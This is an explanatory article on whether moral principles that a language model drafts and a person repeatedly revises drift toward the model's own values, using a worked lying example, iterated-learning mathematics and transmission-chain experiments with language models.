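# Drift toward a language model's own values when people repeatedly revise the moral principles it writes for them

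## The loop of writing and revising principles

An induce-and-revise loop uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help work out a person's moral principles. The person gives verdicts on a set of concrete situations, and the model writes a general principle that fits them. The person corrects the principle, looks at the situations again with the corrected wording in mind, and gives the result back to the model, which writes a new version. Each round is called a cycle, and the person can repeat it as many times as they want.

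Here, a case judgment is a person's verdict on one concrete situation, such as "this lie was wrong". A principle is a general statement in ordinary language that fits a set of case judgments and explains them.

Researchers have long studied a related process called iterated learning, in which each learner learns from someone who learned in the same way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the material passed along comes to reflect the learners' biases, and in some restricted cases it mirrors them exactly. An induce-and-revise loop also passes material through learners repeatedly, and every second learner is the same model. After enough cycles, the principles may reflect the model's values more than the person's.

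### Two cycles of an example

Ruth, a fictional user, judges six cases about lying. Most follow examples in a Chicago Booth article about Emma Levine's research on when people find deception ethical. The last follows a dilemma that Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave to language models in *Think Before You Lie*.

| Case | Ruth's first judgment | After she edits the principle |
|---|---|---|
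| 1. Minutes before a presentation, a colleague asks how his ill-fitting suit looks. Ruth says it looks good. | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 2. A friend, still at home, asks whether her outfit suits her. Ruth says yes and thinks no. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3. The friend asks the same question when they are already at the bar. | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 4. On an ordinary Friday, an employee on a layoff list asks his manager whether his job is safe. The manager says yes. | Wrong | Wrong |
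| 5. The employee asks on the eve of his wedding, with no time to look for work before it. | Acceptable | Wrong |
| 6. A manager praises a man for his teammate's analysis, and he claims the work as his own. | Wrong | Wrong |

The model receives the cases with Ruth's first judgments and writes, "Lying is wrong unless the truth would cause the listener needless pain and the listener would want to be spared it." This principle fits all six cases. Ruth finds "needless pain" vague, so she changes the sentence to "Lying is wrong unless the truth would hurt the listener, the listener could do nothing about it, and the listener would want to be spared it." She keeps the final clause because it contradicts none of her judgments.

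Then she goes through the cases again with the edited principle beside her. She keeps five of her verdicts but changes the one on the wedding to "wrong", because she imagines the employee finding out a week later that his manager lied to his face and doubts that he would be grateful. The case was always close. In Levine's study, 52 percent of participants accepted the manager's lie on the eve of the wedding, compared with just under 23 percent on an ordinary Friday.

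In the second cycle, the model receives Ruth's revised judgments. The only lies she still judges acceptable are those in the suit and bar cases, and both concern someone's looks. So the model writes, "Lying is wrong, except for small reassurances about appearance when it is too late to change anything." Ruth finds that this principle fits all her revised judgments and accepts it.

Ruth came to the stricter view without anyone arguing for it. The model added a clause that she had no reason to delete, the clause decided one close judgment, and that judgment allowed a narrower principle. It is hard to tell from the record of the two cycles whether she drifted or learned something. It is fair to ask what the employee would have wanted, and Ruth may be glad she thought of the question.

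### Why anyone would build such a loop

Philosophers call what Ruth is doing reflective equilibrium. In this method, which John Rawls proposed for ethics, a person adjusts principles and judgments until they agree. When a firm judgment clashes with an otherwise convincing principle, either one may have to be given up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls also counted general convictions as judgments, whereas the loop starts only from concrete cases.

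The method is laborious. Many people have firm reactions to cases but no ready principles to explain them, and writing one sentence that covers thirty reactions takes skill. Language models can now draft such principles. *ConstitutionMaker* (2023) is a web tool in which a user praises, criticizes or rewrites a chatbot's replies, and a model turns the feedback into principles for the chatbot to follow. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about their values and write them on cards, and 89 percent of the participants felt well represented by the process.

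The people who propose such tools have different aims. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, hope to improve self-knowledge with a model that would use someone's writing to infer that person's shifting values and state them openly. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, focuses on the AI system itself. Developers already train models on written principles, and Brophy argues that their methods resemble reflective equilibrium but mostly lack its two-way revision, in which principles and judgments about cases can each overturn the other. An induce-and-revise loop would add this two-way revision.

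In wide reflective equilibrium, the version of the method that Rawls endorsed, a person considers many rival principles and the arguments for each. Ruth considered one draft per cycle. She could reject or amend it, but she never saw the alternatives the model had not chosen. Rawls allowed that the course of reflection may affect a person's conclusions, and in Ruth's case the model set much of that course.

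### Why the judgments never fix the principle

The principle that Ruth edited in the first cycle, here called the consent principle, requires that the listener would want the lie. Without its last clause, it becomes the needless-pain principle: "Lying is wrong unless the truth would hurt the listener and the listener could do nothing about it." This shorter principle is close to what Levine found when she asked people about lies. It fits Ruth's first six judgments just as well, because whenever she accepted a lie, she also supposed that the listener would have wanted it.

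The two principles disagree on a seventh case. A car kills a friend's dog while the friend is abroad, and nobody saw the driver. The friend has always said that she wants the truth, however bad, but Ruth tells her that the dog died in its sleep. The lie is acceptable under the needless-pain principle but wrong under the consent principle. We can't tell from the six judgments which principle is Ruth's. A judgment about this lie would rule out one of them, but there would still be other pairs of principles that agree on all seven cases and disagree on an eighth. More than one principle will fit a person's judgments, however many cases they judge.

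Something other than the data must therefore determine what the model writes. This is its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favor one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. A preference for short sentences or for honesty would count. When the bias is expressed as probabilities, it is called a prior, which is the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data at hand.

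Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how much room this leaves. The odds between two hypotheses after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose that the model's prior favors the consent principle by 4 to 1, and that people apply whatever principle they hold correctly 95 percent of the time. Ruth's six judgments then have the same probability under both principles, 0.95⁶ or about 0.74, and the odds stay where they were:

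4 × (0.74 / 0.74) = 4

Six hundred more cases of the same kind would leave the odds at 4 to 1. But if Ruth calls the lie about the dog acceptable, that one verdict has probability 0.05 under the consent principle and 0.95 under the needless-pain principle. The odds fall to 4 × (0.05 / 0.95), or about 0.21, which gives the needless-pain principle a probability of 83 percent. The bias decides which principle is favored only when the cases don't distinguish between them.

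In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), models wrote principles to explain people's choices between pairs of texts. The paper describes the result as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the choices. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same task, reports that different methods can produce principles that reproduce the choices equally well but differ substantially in content.

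A model default is the value or wording that a language model tends toward when the input leaves the matter open. Researchers can observe these defaults, but the model has no list of prior probabilities for moral principles that they could read. Some evidence exists about the defaults on lying. Yuan's team at Google DeepMind gave several models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as losing a raise by giving a teammate due credit. The models favored the honest option about 80 percent of the time when asked for an immediate answer, and were more likely to choose it when they reasoned first. When the team paraphrased a dilemma or sampled a new answer, advice to deceive often changed to advice to be honest, while the opposite change was rare.

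Most of Ruth's cases concern kind lies, and a default against selfish ones may not extend to them, so a developer's stated intentions are more relevant here. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, acknowledges that many people approve of white lies but says Claude should not tell even those. This rule covers only Claude's own assertions. The document states that it does not settle how Claude should value honesty in general, so a Claude model could write a lenient principle for Ruth without breaking any rule of its own. An experiment could test whether the stricter standard affects what it writes for other people. Lying is a good subject for such a test because Levine found eight kinds of situation in which most people accept a lie, so a drift toward strictness would be noticeable.

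### What goes back to the model

The loop comes in two versions. In one, only the current principle, the current judgments, or both carry over to the next cycle. Ruth's loop worked this way, so by the second cycle nothing in the model's input recorded that she had ever accepted the lie on the eve of the wedding. In the other version, the model receives the person's original judgments again in every cycle, along with any later revisions. These originals are called retained judgments. If the model had kept receiving Ruth's original six, the principle about appearance would have failed on the wedding case, and the model would have had to write a broader principle or point out the conflict to her.

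Real tools may not make clear whether they keep a person's early judgments when a principle is revised. The judgments stay in the conversation, at least for a while, if the person continues in one long chat, but they are lost if the person pastes last week's principle into a new chat. Clifford and colleagues use a procedure that keeps the original data, although no person does the revising. When a principle performs poorly, the model that rewrites it gets examples from that data where the principle succeeded and where it failed.

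A careful designer need not always retain the original verdicts, and philosophers have disagreed about much the same choice. Catherine Elgin holds that initial commitments deserve a presumption in their favor, because without them a set of beliefs could be coherent merely by ignoring whatever counts against it. Michael DePaul gives them no priority over later ones, since people sometimes undergo a moral conversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that later judgments can override initial ones, but some dispute over whether the initial ones keep a weak priority. In the loop, if Ruth has really changed her mind about the wedding, retaining her old verdict pulls every new draft back toward a view she has given up. A sensible compromise would keep the originals and let her explicitly withdraw one.

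Retaining the original judgments also doesn't limit the model's bias in the case of the dog. None of those judgments covers that case, so the bias can affect how it is handled as much in the tenth cycle as in the first.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Asking whether the loop drifts to the model's values can mean asking whether it settles at all, so that further cycles stop changing the principle, or whether it settles at the model's defaults. When many people use the same model, it can also mean asking whether their values or texts become more alike, which is called homogenization.

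For example, each person's tolerance for lies could be scored from 0 to 10. Ruth starts at 8, her brother Tom starts at 4, and the model's default is 2. If both loops settle at 2, the answer to all three questions is yes. If Ruth settles at 6 and Tom at 2, both have moved toward the default, but the gap between them is still 4. If both settle at 6, the gap has closed, but Tom has moved away from the default. Ruth might also never settle and keep moving between 5 and 8, though the share of cycles she spends at each level could still become steady.

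Philosophers already draw some of these distinctions. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a formal model that separates equilibrium as an end state from the process of reaching it. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) argue that the literature has underestimated how hard it is to coordinate convergence within one person with convergence between people.

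A person's final principle is also not enough to show whether the model influenced them. Ruth's was stricter than her first judgments. A model that leaned toward honesty would produce that result, but so might an hour of thinking about lies without a model. If she repeated the loop from the same six judgments with a model that leaned toward kindness and ended up just as strict, the strictness would have come from her rather than from the model.

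## Why a chain of identical learners ends at their prior

Ruth's loop has two learners with different priors, a person and a model. The mathematics is simpler when every learner has the same prior, and *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where a chain of such learners ends. Griffiths and Kalish wanted to explain why human languages share so many features, so each learner learns a language from a few utterances and then speaks it to the next. But the proof doesn't depend on language, and they expected the result to hold for legends, religious concepts and social norms too. Here the hypotheses are moral principles and the data are case judgments.

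### The chain and the proof

The first learner sees some case judgments and works out how probable each principle is in light of them. This is the posterior probability, which comes from Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

In this formula, h is a principle and d is the set of judgments. P(h) is the prior, and P(d | h) is the probability that someone who holds the principle would give those judgments. P(d) is the average of that probability over all the principles, weighted by their priors. The learner then picks a principle at random, with each principle's chance of being picked equal to its posterior probability. She judges new cases by that principle. The next learner sees only those new judgments and does the same.

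Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. A prior in this sense need not be a belief. It need not be innate either, since it can reflect what the learner picked up elsewhere, which for a language model would include the effects of its training.

Each learner's pick depends only on the previous learner's pick, so the sequence of principles is a Markov chain. A transition matrix describes the chain completely by listing the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. If the chain can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle in a fixed rhythm, it has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the states that further steps leave unchanged. The chain approaches this distribution from any starting point.

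Griffiths and Kalish proved that the stationary distribution over hypotheses is the prior. Suppose that at some step a learner holds each principle with exactly its prior probability. The judgments d then occur with probability P(d), since P(d) is the average over principles weighted by the prior. The next learner picks principle h with probability P(h | d). To get her overall chance of holding h, we add up over every set of judgments she might see:

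Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h) × Σ P(d | h) = P(h)

The first equality is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(d). The last equality holds because the probabilities of all the judgments that a holder of h could give add up to 1. So if one learner's probabilities match the prior, the next learner's do too. Because the chain has only one stationary distribution, it converges to the prior from every starting point.

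Griffiths and Kalish also give an intuitive reason. The judgments at the start of the chain are a single piece of information whose effect weakens as each learner replaces them with new ones, while the prior affects the outcome at every step.

After a chain reaches the prior, the principles can keep changing and the learners can still disagree. Kirby points out in the lecture slides *Simulating Language 8* that languages go on changing after a chain reaches its stationary distribution, and only the probability of finding each one is stable. If the prior gives one principle 70 percent and another 30 percent, a long chain will spend about 70 percent of its steps at the first and keep switching between them.

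### An example with two principles

Two principles fitted all six of Ruth's first judgments. The consent principle allows a lie only if the listener would want it, and the needless-pain principle does not have that condition. Suppose every learner gives the consent principle a prior of 0.7 and the needless-pain principle 0.3. Each learner passes on one judgment about a lie that only one of the two principles allows, such as telling a friend that her dog died in its sleep. Each learner follows its principle in 80 percent of its judgments.

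A learner who sees the verdict "wrong" gives the consent principle this posterior:

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.903

If she sees "acceptable" instead, the posterior is

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.368

Now suppose that the previous learner held the needless-pain principle. That learner calls the lie acceptable 80 percent of the time and wrong 20 percent of the time, so the chance that the next learner picks the consent principle is

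0.8 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 0.903 = 0.475

The same calculation gives a 0.204 chance of switching from the consent principle to the needless-pain principle. In the long run, switches in the two directions must be equally common. If x is the long-run probability of the consent principle, then x × 0.204 = (1 − x) × 0.475, which gives x = 0.70, the prior.

The speed of convergence depends on the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. With two states, this eigenvalue equals 1 minus the two switching probabilities, here 1 − 0.475 − 0.204, or about 0.32. Each step multiplies the remaining distance from the stationary distribution by this number. The table shows the probability that a learner holds the consent principle, for chains that start at each principle.

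| Steps after the start | Chain starts at the consent principle | Chain starts at the needless-pain principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

After four steps, the starting principle makes almost no difference. It would matter even less if the learners passed on judgments of the lie about the ill-fitting suit. Both principles allow that lie, so a judgment of it would give the next learner no evidence about which principle was used. She would be left with her prior, and the chain would reach it in one step.

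Griffiths and Kalish noticed that their model is a form of Gibbs sampling, which statisticians had used for decades to draw random values from complicated probability distributions. With two variables, Gibbs sampling alternates between them, drawing each one given the current value of the other. Iterated learning does the same with hypotheses and data, since each learner draws a hypothesis given the data it sees, and then produces new data given that hypothesis. Results about Gibbs sampling therefore apply to iterated learning, including that the distance from the stationary distribution shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step, as it does in the table.

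### Learners who always choose the most probable principle

The learners so far pick a principle at random in proportion to its posterior probability, which is called sampling. A learner could instead always choose the principle with the highest posterior, which is called maximizing. Maximizing changes the result a great deal, though it is arguably the more sensible policy because it gives the best chance of recovering the previous learner's principle.

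In the example, a maximizing learner who sees "wrong" chooses the consent principle, which has a posterior of 0.903. If she sees "acceptable", the consent principle's posterior is only 0.368, so she chooses the needless-pain principle. The chance of a switch is 0.2 in both directions, so in the long run the chain spends half its time at each principle, and the prior of 0.7 has no effect on that split.

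With a prior of 0.85, even the verdict "acceptable" leaves the consent principle ahead:

0.2 × 0.85 / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.586

The learner now chooses the consent principle whatever she sees, and so does everyone after her. A prior that favored the principle at 85 percent has led to it being chosen 100 percent of the time, in one step. The change happens at a prior of 80 percent, where the prior balances the reliability of a single verdict.

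Uninformative cases make it much easier for a slight bias to dominate. Suppose half the judgments concern lies like the one about the suit. A maximizing learner who sees such a judgment chooses whichever principle has the higher prior, even if its lead is tiny. By Griffiths and Kalish's formulas, the chain then spends 86 percent of its time at the consent principle, whether that principle's prior is 0.51 or 0.79.

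Griffiths and Kalish also simulated a more extreme case, in which learners chose among 260 small languages. Four were compositional, which means that the parts of an utterance match the parts of its meaning, and the other 256 assigned words to meanings arbitrarily. Each compositional language had a twin among the arbitrary ones that produced the same utterances, so learners could not tell the two apart however much data they saw. When the compositional languages had a total prior of 1 percent, each twin was about one and a half times as probable as its compositional counterpart. Sampling learners chose a compositional language about 1 percent of the time, but maximizing learners never did.

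Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths studied maximizing learners further in a 2007 paper. *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, an earlier conference version by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives figures for a language with four meanings, each of which can take one of four forms. A language is fully regular if all its meanings take the same form, which is true of only 4 of the 256 possible languages. The learners had a weak preference for regularity, which gave these four languages a combined prior probability of about 2 percent. In the long run, about 58 percent of learners in the chain had one of these languages when each learner saw ten examples, and about 84 percent did when each saw three.

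In *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, a review of this research, Kirby (2017) concludes that the existence of a bias matters but its strength does not. In the two-principle example, this is true for priors between 0.5 and 0.8, but strength does make a difference when the prior passes 0.8.

Whether a language model behaves more like a sampler or a maximizer would therefore matter in an induce-and-revise loop. Smith (2011) reports in *Learning Bias, Cultural Evolution of Language, and the Biological Evolution of the Language Faculty* that sampling has matched human behavior well in several studies. A language model usually gives somewhat different answers when asked the same thing twice, which looks like sampling. But if only the wording differs and the principle is always the same, the model is closer to a maximizer, and a mild preference for strictness could lead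 it to choose the stricter principle in every draft.

### How much each learner passes on

More data slows the drift. If each learner in the example passes on several judgments about lies on which the two principles disagree, the set is less likely to be misleading, so the next learner is more likely to recover the same principle. In the long run, a chain of sampling learners still ends at their prior.

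| Judgments passed on | Second eigenvalue | Steps until less than 5 percent of the starting difference remains | Long-run probability of the consent principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 54 | 0.70 |

Passing on ten judgments instead of one delays the drift by about fifty steps but doesn't prevent it. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) makes the general point that a chain like this cannot keep its starting hypothesis beyond the mixing time, roughly the number of steps the chain needs to get close to its stationary distribution. In practice, the delay may matter most, because a person who stops after five cycles has little reason to worry about what happens at the fiftieth.

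For maximizing learners, the amount of data also changes the long-run result. With a prior of 0.85 and five judgments, a learner gives up the consent principle only if at least four of the five go against it. This happens occasionally, so the chain spends about 98 percent of its time at the consent principle rather than all of it.

The same reasoning works for values on a scale, such as tolerance for lies from 0 to 10. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, analyzed learners who estimate an average from m noisy observations. On average, each step keeps a fixed share c of the distance from the prior's mean:

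c = 1 / (1 + noise variance / (m × prior variance))

Suppose the prior's mean is 2, the chain starts at 8, and the noise variance is four times the prior variance. With four observations per step, c is 0.5, and the expected value goes from 8 to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75. With forty observations, c is about 0.91, and after three steps the expected value is still 6.5.

### When a chain gets stuck

The result fails if the chain can't move freely between hypotheses. If learners never misapply their principles, for example, someone who holds the needless-pain principle will always call the lie about the dog acceptable, and the next learner will always infer that principle from the answer. Both switching probabilities are then zero and the second eigenvalue is 1, so the starting difference never shrinks and every later learner holds the first learner's principle, whatever the prior.

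Griffiths and Kalish call such states sinks, because a chain that enters one never leaves. A chain with several sinks eventually enters one of them, and its starting state affects which. When only one sink is reachable, the chain ends there wherever it starts, as happened with maximizing learners and a prior of 0.85.

A chain can also be nearly stuck. If learners misapply their principles 1 percent of the time and pass on one judgment, a chain of sampling learners that starts at the needless-pain principle will stay there for about thirty steps on average. Someone who watched only the first ten steps would probably conclude that the chain had settled.

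Ruth's loop might get stuck in this way if she judged every new case by the principle about appearance from her second cycle and the model kept returning that principle unchanged. With a different first draft, the loop might have got stuck on a different principle. A principle that has stopped changing may therefore reflect the first draft more than the model's overall prior.

### Chains of people

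Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish tested the theory in the laboratory in 2007. They had participants learn the relation between two lengths, because they already knew people's biases on this task. Earlier studies had found that people learn the relation most easily when one length increases in a straight line with the other. Each participant saw a horizontal bar on a screen, guessed the height of the vertical bar that went with it, and then saw the correct height. After fifty such trials, the participant answered further trials without feedback, and those answers became the "correct" heights for the next person.

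The researchers put 288 students into 32 chains of nine. Some chains started with this rising line and others with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Griffiths and colleagues report in their later paper that 28 of the 32 chains ended at the rising line, whatever the first person had seen. Three ended at the falling line, and one didn't settle. We would expect this if people's prior gives most of its weight to the rising line and a little to the falling one, though nine steps are too few to measure the stationary distribution precisely.

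The 2013 paper tested how the amount of training data affects a chain. Every chain started with the falling line and ended when someone's answers clearly followed the rising line, or after eleven people. When each person trained on four examples, all five chains switched to the rising line, after between one and ten people. Only two of five switched when each person trained on forty different examples. Two of five also switched when people saw four examples ten times each, which suggests that repetition may help preserve the falling line as much as variety does. With five chains in each group, these differences are only rough, but their direction fits the theory.

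Kirby's review describes another experiment, by Tamariz and Kirby, that bears on how a loop returns a principle to the model. Participants copied an abstract drawing and passed the copy on. The drawings became simpler along the chain when participants drew from memory, but when the original stayed in view, the drawings changed and remained as complex as before. The bias therefore had its effect when people had to reconstruct the drawing. By analogy, a model's prior should influence the principle less if the model lightly edits Ruth's current sentence than if it writes a new one from her judgments.

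These experiments support the theory for simple tasks. But the participants had no firm convictions about the heights of bars, whereas Ruth already had views about lying when she first opened the chatbot.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs several conditions, and an induce-and-revise loop breaks most of them.

- All learners have the same prior over the same set of hypotheses. Ruth and the model don't, and a chain of learners with different priors need not end at any one learner's prior.
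- No data comes from outside the chain. Retained judgments would break this condition, as would any new experience that changes Ruth's mind. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) models chains in which every learner also gets fresh evidence from the world.
- Nobody remembers anything from before the last step. Ruth remembers her earlier judgments even if the model's input no longer contains them.
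- Each learner learns from one predecessor. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, let sampling learners draw three pieces of data from different members of a large population. With a prior of 0.6 for one of two languages and an even split at the start, 98 percent of the population ended up with that language. If it started with less than about 45 percent, the other language took over.
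- Learners know how the data arises. In the example, they know that people follow their principles 80 percent of the time. A model that took every verdict of Ruth's as deliberate would read too much into her slips.
- There is no selection, so no hypothesis has an advantage in transmission apart from how easily people learn it. Griffiths and Kalish warn that selection could easily upset their result. Ruth selects whenever she throws out a draft because she dislikes it.

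The learners may not have to follow Bayes' rule exactly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites 2019 work by Ferdinand and colleagues that found similar dynamics in learners that gradually adjust to reduce their errors, much as neural networks do in training. The proposed explanation is that any chain of imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction behaves this way. This makes it more plausible that a language model's biases would build up over repeated steps, but without Bayes' rule the chain is not guaranteed to end exactly at a prior.

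## Whether chains of language models drift to the models' defaults

Language models need not follow Bayes' rule, so the convergence theorem can't settle where a chain of them ends. Researchers have had to run the chains to find out. Most use the same transmission chain design as the experiments with people. A model receives a text and an instruction, then a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the earlier step, receives the result and the same instruction. This continues for dozens of steps. Nobody corrects the text along the way, so the experiments suggest what might happen to a principle if Ruth accepted every draft.

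### Measuring an attractor

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran such chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They started with 20 human-written texts and used three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran each combination of model, instruction and starting text five times, with 50 steps each time, for a total of 1,800 chains. Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

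The researchers were looking for attractors. An attractor is a state toward which a chain moves from many different starting points. For each model, instruction and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

Here I is the intercept of the line and s is its slope, which is the share of a difference between two starting texts that remains after 50 steps. If another 50 steps would change the result by the same rule, and so would the 50 after that, the value approaches a fixed point whenever s lies between −1 and 1:

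position = I / (1 − s)

The strength of the attractor is 1 − s. It is 0 when differences between the starting texts last, and 1 when the starting value no longer helps to predict the final one.

Suppose Ruth again started at 8 out of 10 for tolerance of lies and Tom at 4, and the fit gave I = 1.2 and s = 0.4. The attractor would be at 1.2 / 0.6 = 2, with a strength of 0.6. After 50 steps Ruth's chain would be at 1.2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and Tom's at 2.8, so the gap would have shrunk from 4 to 1.6.

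All the combinations that Perez and colleagues tested had an attractor in this sense. Its strength depended heavily on the instruction, and was greatest for "continue", then "take inspiration", then "rephrase". In a further experiment they varied only how much freedom the instruction left, and more freedom again led to a stronger attractor. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and it fell quickly to almost zero in nearly every chain. Positivity hardly changed when the models rephrased.

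The effect of freedom supports the prediction, drawn from the analogy with the copied drawings, that a model's bias should matter more when it drafts a principle from Ruth's judgments than when it edits her wording.

A model's effect after one step may not predict its effect after many. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine. Perez and colleagues also compared two models with their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. This training strengthened the pull toward low toxicity and weakened the pull on reading difficulty. They suggest that it strengthens attractors where people's preferences are strong and uniform. If so, a model's pull on a widely shared moral view could be stronger than its pull on a contested one, but they tested no moral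 views.

The strength over 50 steps doesn't show how fast the drift happens. If s = 0.4 and a chain closed the same share of the remaining distance at every step, that share would be about 1.8 percent, and someone who stopped after five cycles would have moved only about 9 percent of the way. A chain that moved mostly in the first few steps could have the same s.

Chains can also end away from a strong attractor's position. In the chains of both Llama models, positivity values fell into two groups. A straight line fitted to such data can put the attractor between the groups, where few texts end up.

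A chain can also settle without drifting in any particular direction. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most probable next word, most chains soon began repeating themselves. One model ended up alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", which kept the meaning of the first sentence. When the models picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. Geng and colleagues point out that such a chain is not guaranteed to have a single stationary distribution, so different starting sentences may lead to permanently different outcomes.

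### Chains with newer models and political arguments

The models in the telephone-game study date from 2023 and 2024, so its exact figures are out of date. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and longer chains of 100 steps. Each copy of the model received a text and was told to share its important parts with the next AI agent. The researchers ran a chain 100 times for each starting text.

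In one of their experiments, ten short texts gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". At the start, their certainty scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. By the end, all ten had moved to about 4.4. About an eighth of the original range remained, so the strength would be roughly 0.9 by the measure of Perez and colleagues. Texts that started out assertive still ended slightly higher on average (4.54) than those that started out hedged (4.29).

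Other experiments followed a news story with 26 details and a balanced text with three views on data privacy.

| Measure | At the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Range of certainty across ten texts (scale of 0 to 10) | 4.81 | 0.60 |
| Details left in a news story | 26 | 8.8 |
| Viewpoints left in a balanced text | 3 | 0.91 |
| Texts that acknowledge a trade-off | 100% | 59% |
| Advocacy in the balanced text (scale of 1 to 5) | 1.04 | 1.88 |

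Most of the details lost from the news story disappeared within 20 steps. Hedged statements usually lasted only one step, while the name of the city survived in every chain. If principles behaved the same way, Ruth's condition that "the listener could do nothing about it" would be more likely to disappear than the statement that lying is wrong. Part of the loss comes from the instruction to pass on the important parts, which leads the model to cut text. The news story shrank from 195 words to about 50. Cutting might also explain some of the convergence in certainty, since "tentative" and "undeniably" are both easy to drop.

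The experiment closest to Ruth's subject used political arguments. One text gave two arguments for and two against allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family houses, and another did the same for a university's decision to host a controversial speaker. Each side had one argument of a kind that people find persuasive and one weaker argument. After 100 steps, 25 percent of the key ideas in the strong arguments remained, compared with 14 percent in the weak ones. The side an argument supported made almost no difference, with 19 percent remaining in the arguments in favor and 20 percent in those against.

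The weak arguments lost more of their ideas mainly because they shared a text with other arguments. The environmental case for apartments kept 34 percent of its ideas when it was passed down the chain alone, and 14 percent when it was in a text with the other three arguments. A model could therefore change a principle greatly without favoring either side of the moral question. If Ruth's principle rested on one obvious reason and one subtle one, the model would be more likely to drop the subtle one.

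Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had earlier studied which kinds of content survive in such chains. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, they ran five experiments with ChatGPT-3, using stories from previous studies with people. The model favored much the same content as people do, including negative, threatening and social information and details that fit gender stereotypes. Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that such content is common in the training data.

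*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, a later comparison of human and ChatGPT retellings, instead found that emotion stayed stable along the chain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which items from the original story survived, whereas the later study had 1,068 people rate whole retellings, including anything the retellers had made up. With principles, too, someone who checked only whether Ruth's own clauses survived would miss the clause that the model added in her first cycle.

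### Separating a model's own view from its partner's

None of these chains shows directly that the end point is the model's default, because that requires measuring the default separately. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) measured it in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* by asking each model for its opinion before any discussion. They then assigned two copies of the model opinions between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree) and had them argue for five rounds. The 12 topics included whether abortion should be legal, whether the global distribution of wealth is fair and whether only believers in God can be moral.

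After each round, the researchers asked both copies for their current opinion. Their statistical model divides each change of opinion among several influences. The two main ones are the pull of the partner and the topic bias, which is a pull toward the model's own stance on the topic. Without the terms that make both pulls fade over the rounds, this part of the model is

change = α × (partner's opinion − own opinion) + β × (topic attractor − own opinion)

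Suppose a copy starts at 2, its partner is at −1 and the topic attractor is at 0. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.4, the partner changes the copy's opinion by −0.9 and the topic bias changes it by −0.8, so the copy moves to 0.3. This one discussion wouldn't show how much of the change came from the partner. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran 25 discussions for every pair of starting opinions on every topic, which varied the partner's opinion while the attractor stayed fixed for each topic.

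They also measured models' tendency to agree with any statement. They asked about each statement and its negation, such as "The earth is not flat". A model with a real view should reverse its answer, but one model, DolphinMixtral, sometimes agreed with both. If the model in Ruth's loop had this tendency, it might endorse whatever principle she typed, and an observer could mistake this for a shared moral view.

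Opinions usually moved most in the first round and little after that. They often ended close to the model's answer when asked alone, which is the most direct evidence here that exchanges between copies of a model drift to its default. In all six models, topic bias explained more of the changes than any other single influence. Training one model further on messages expressing a given opinion about climate change shifted the end point of its exchanges toward that opinion.

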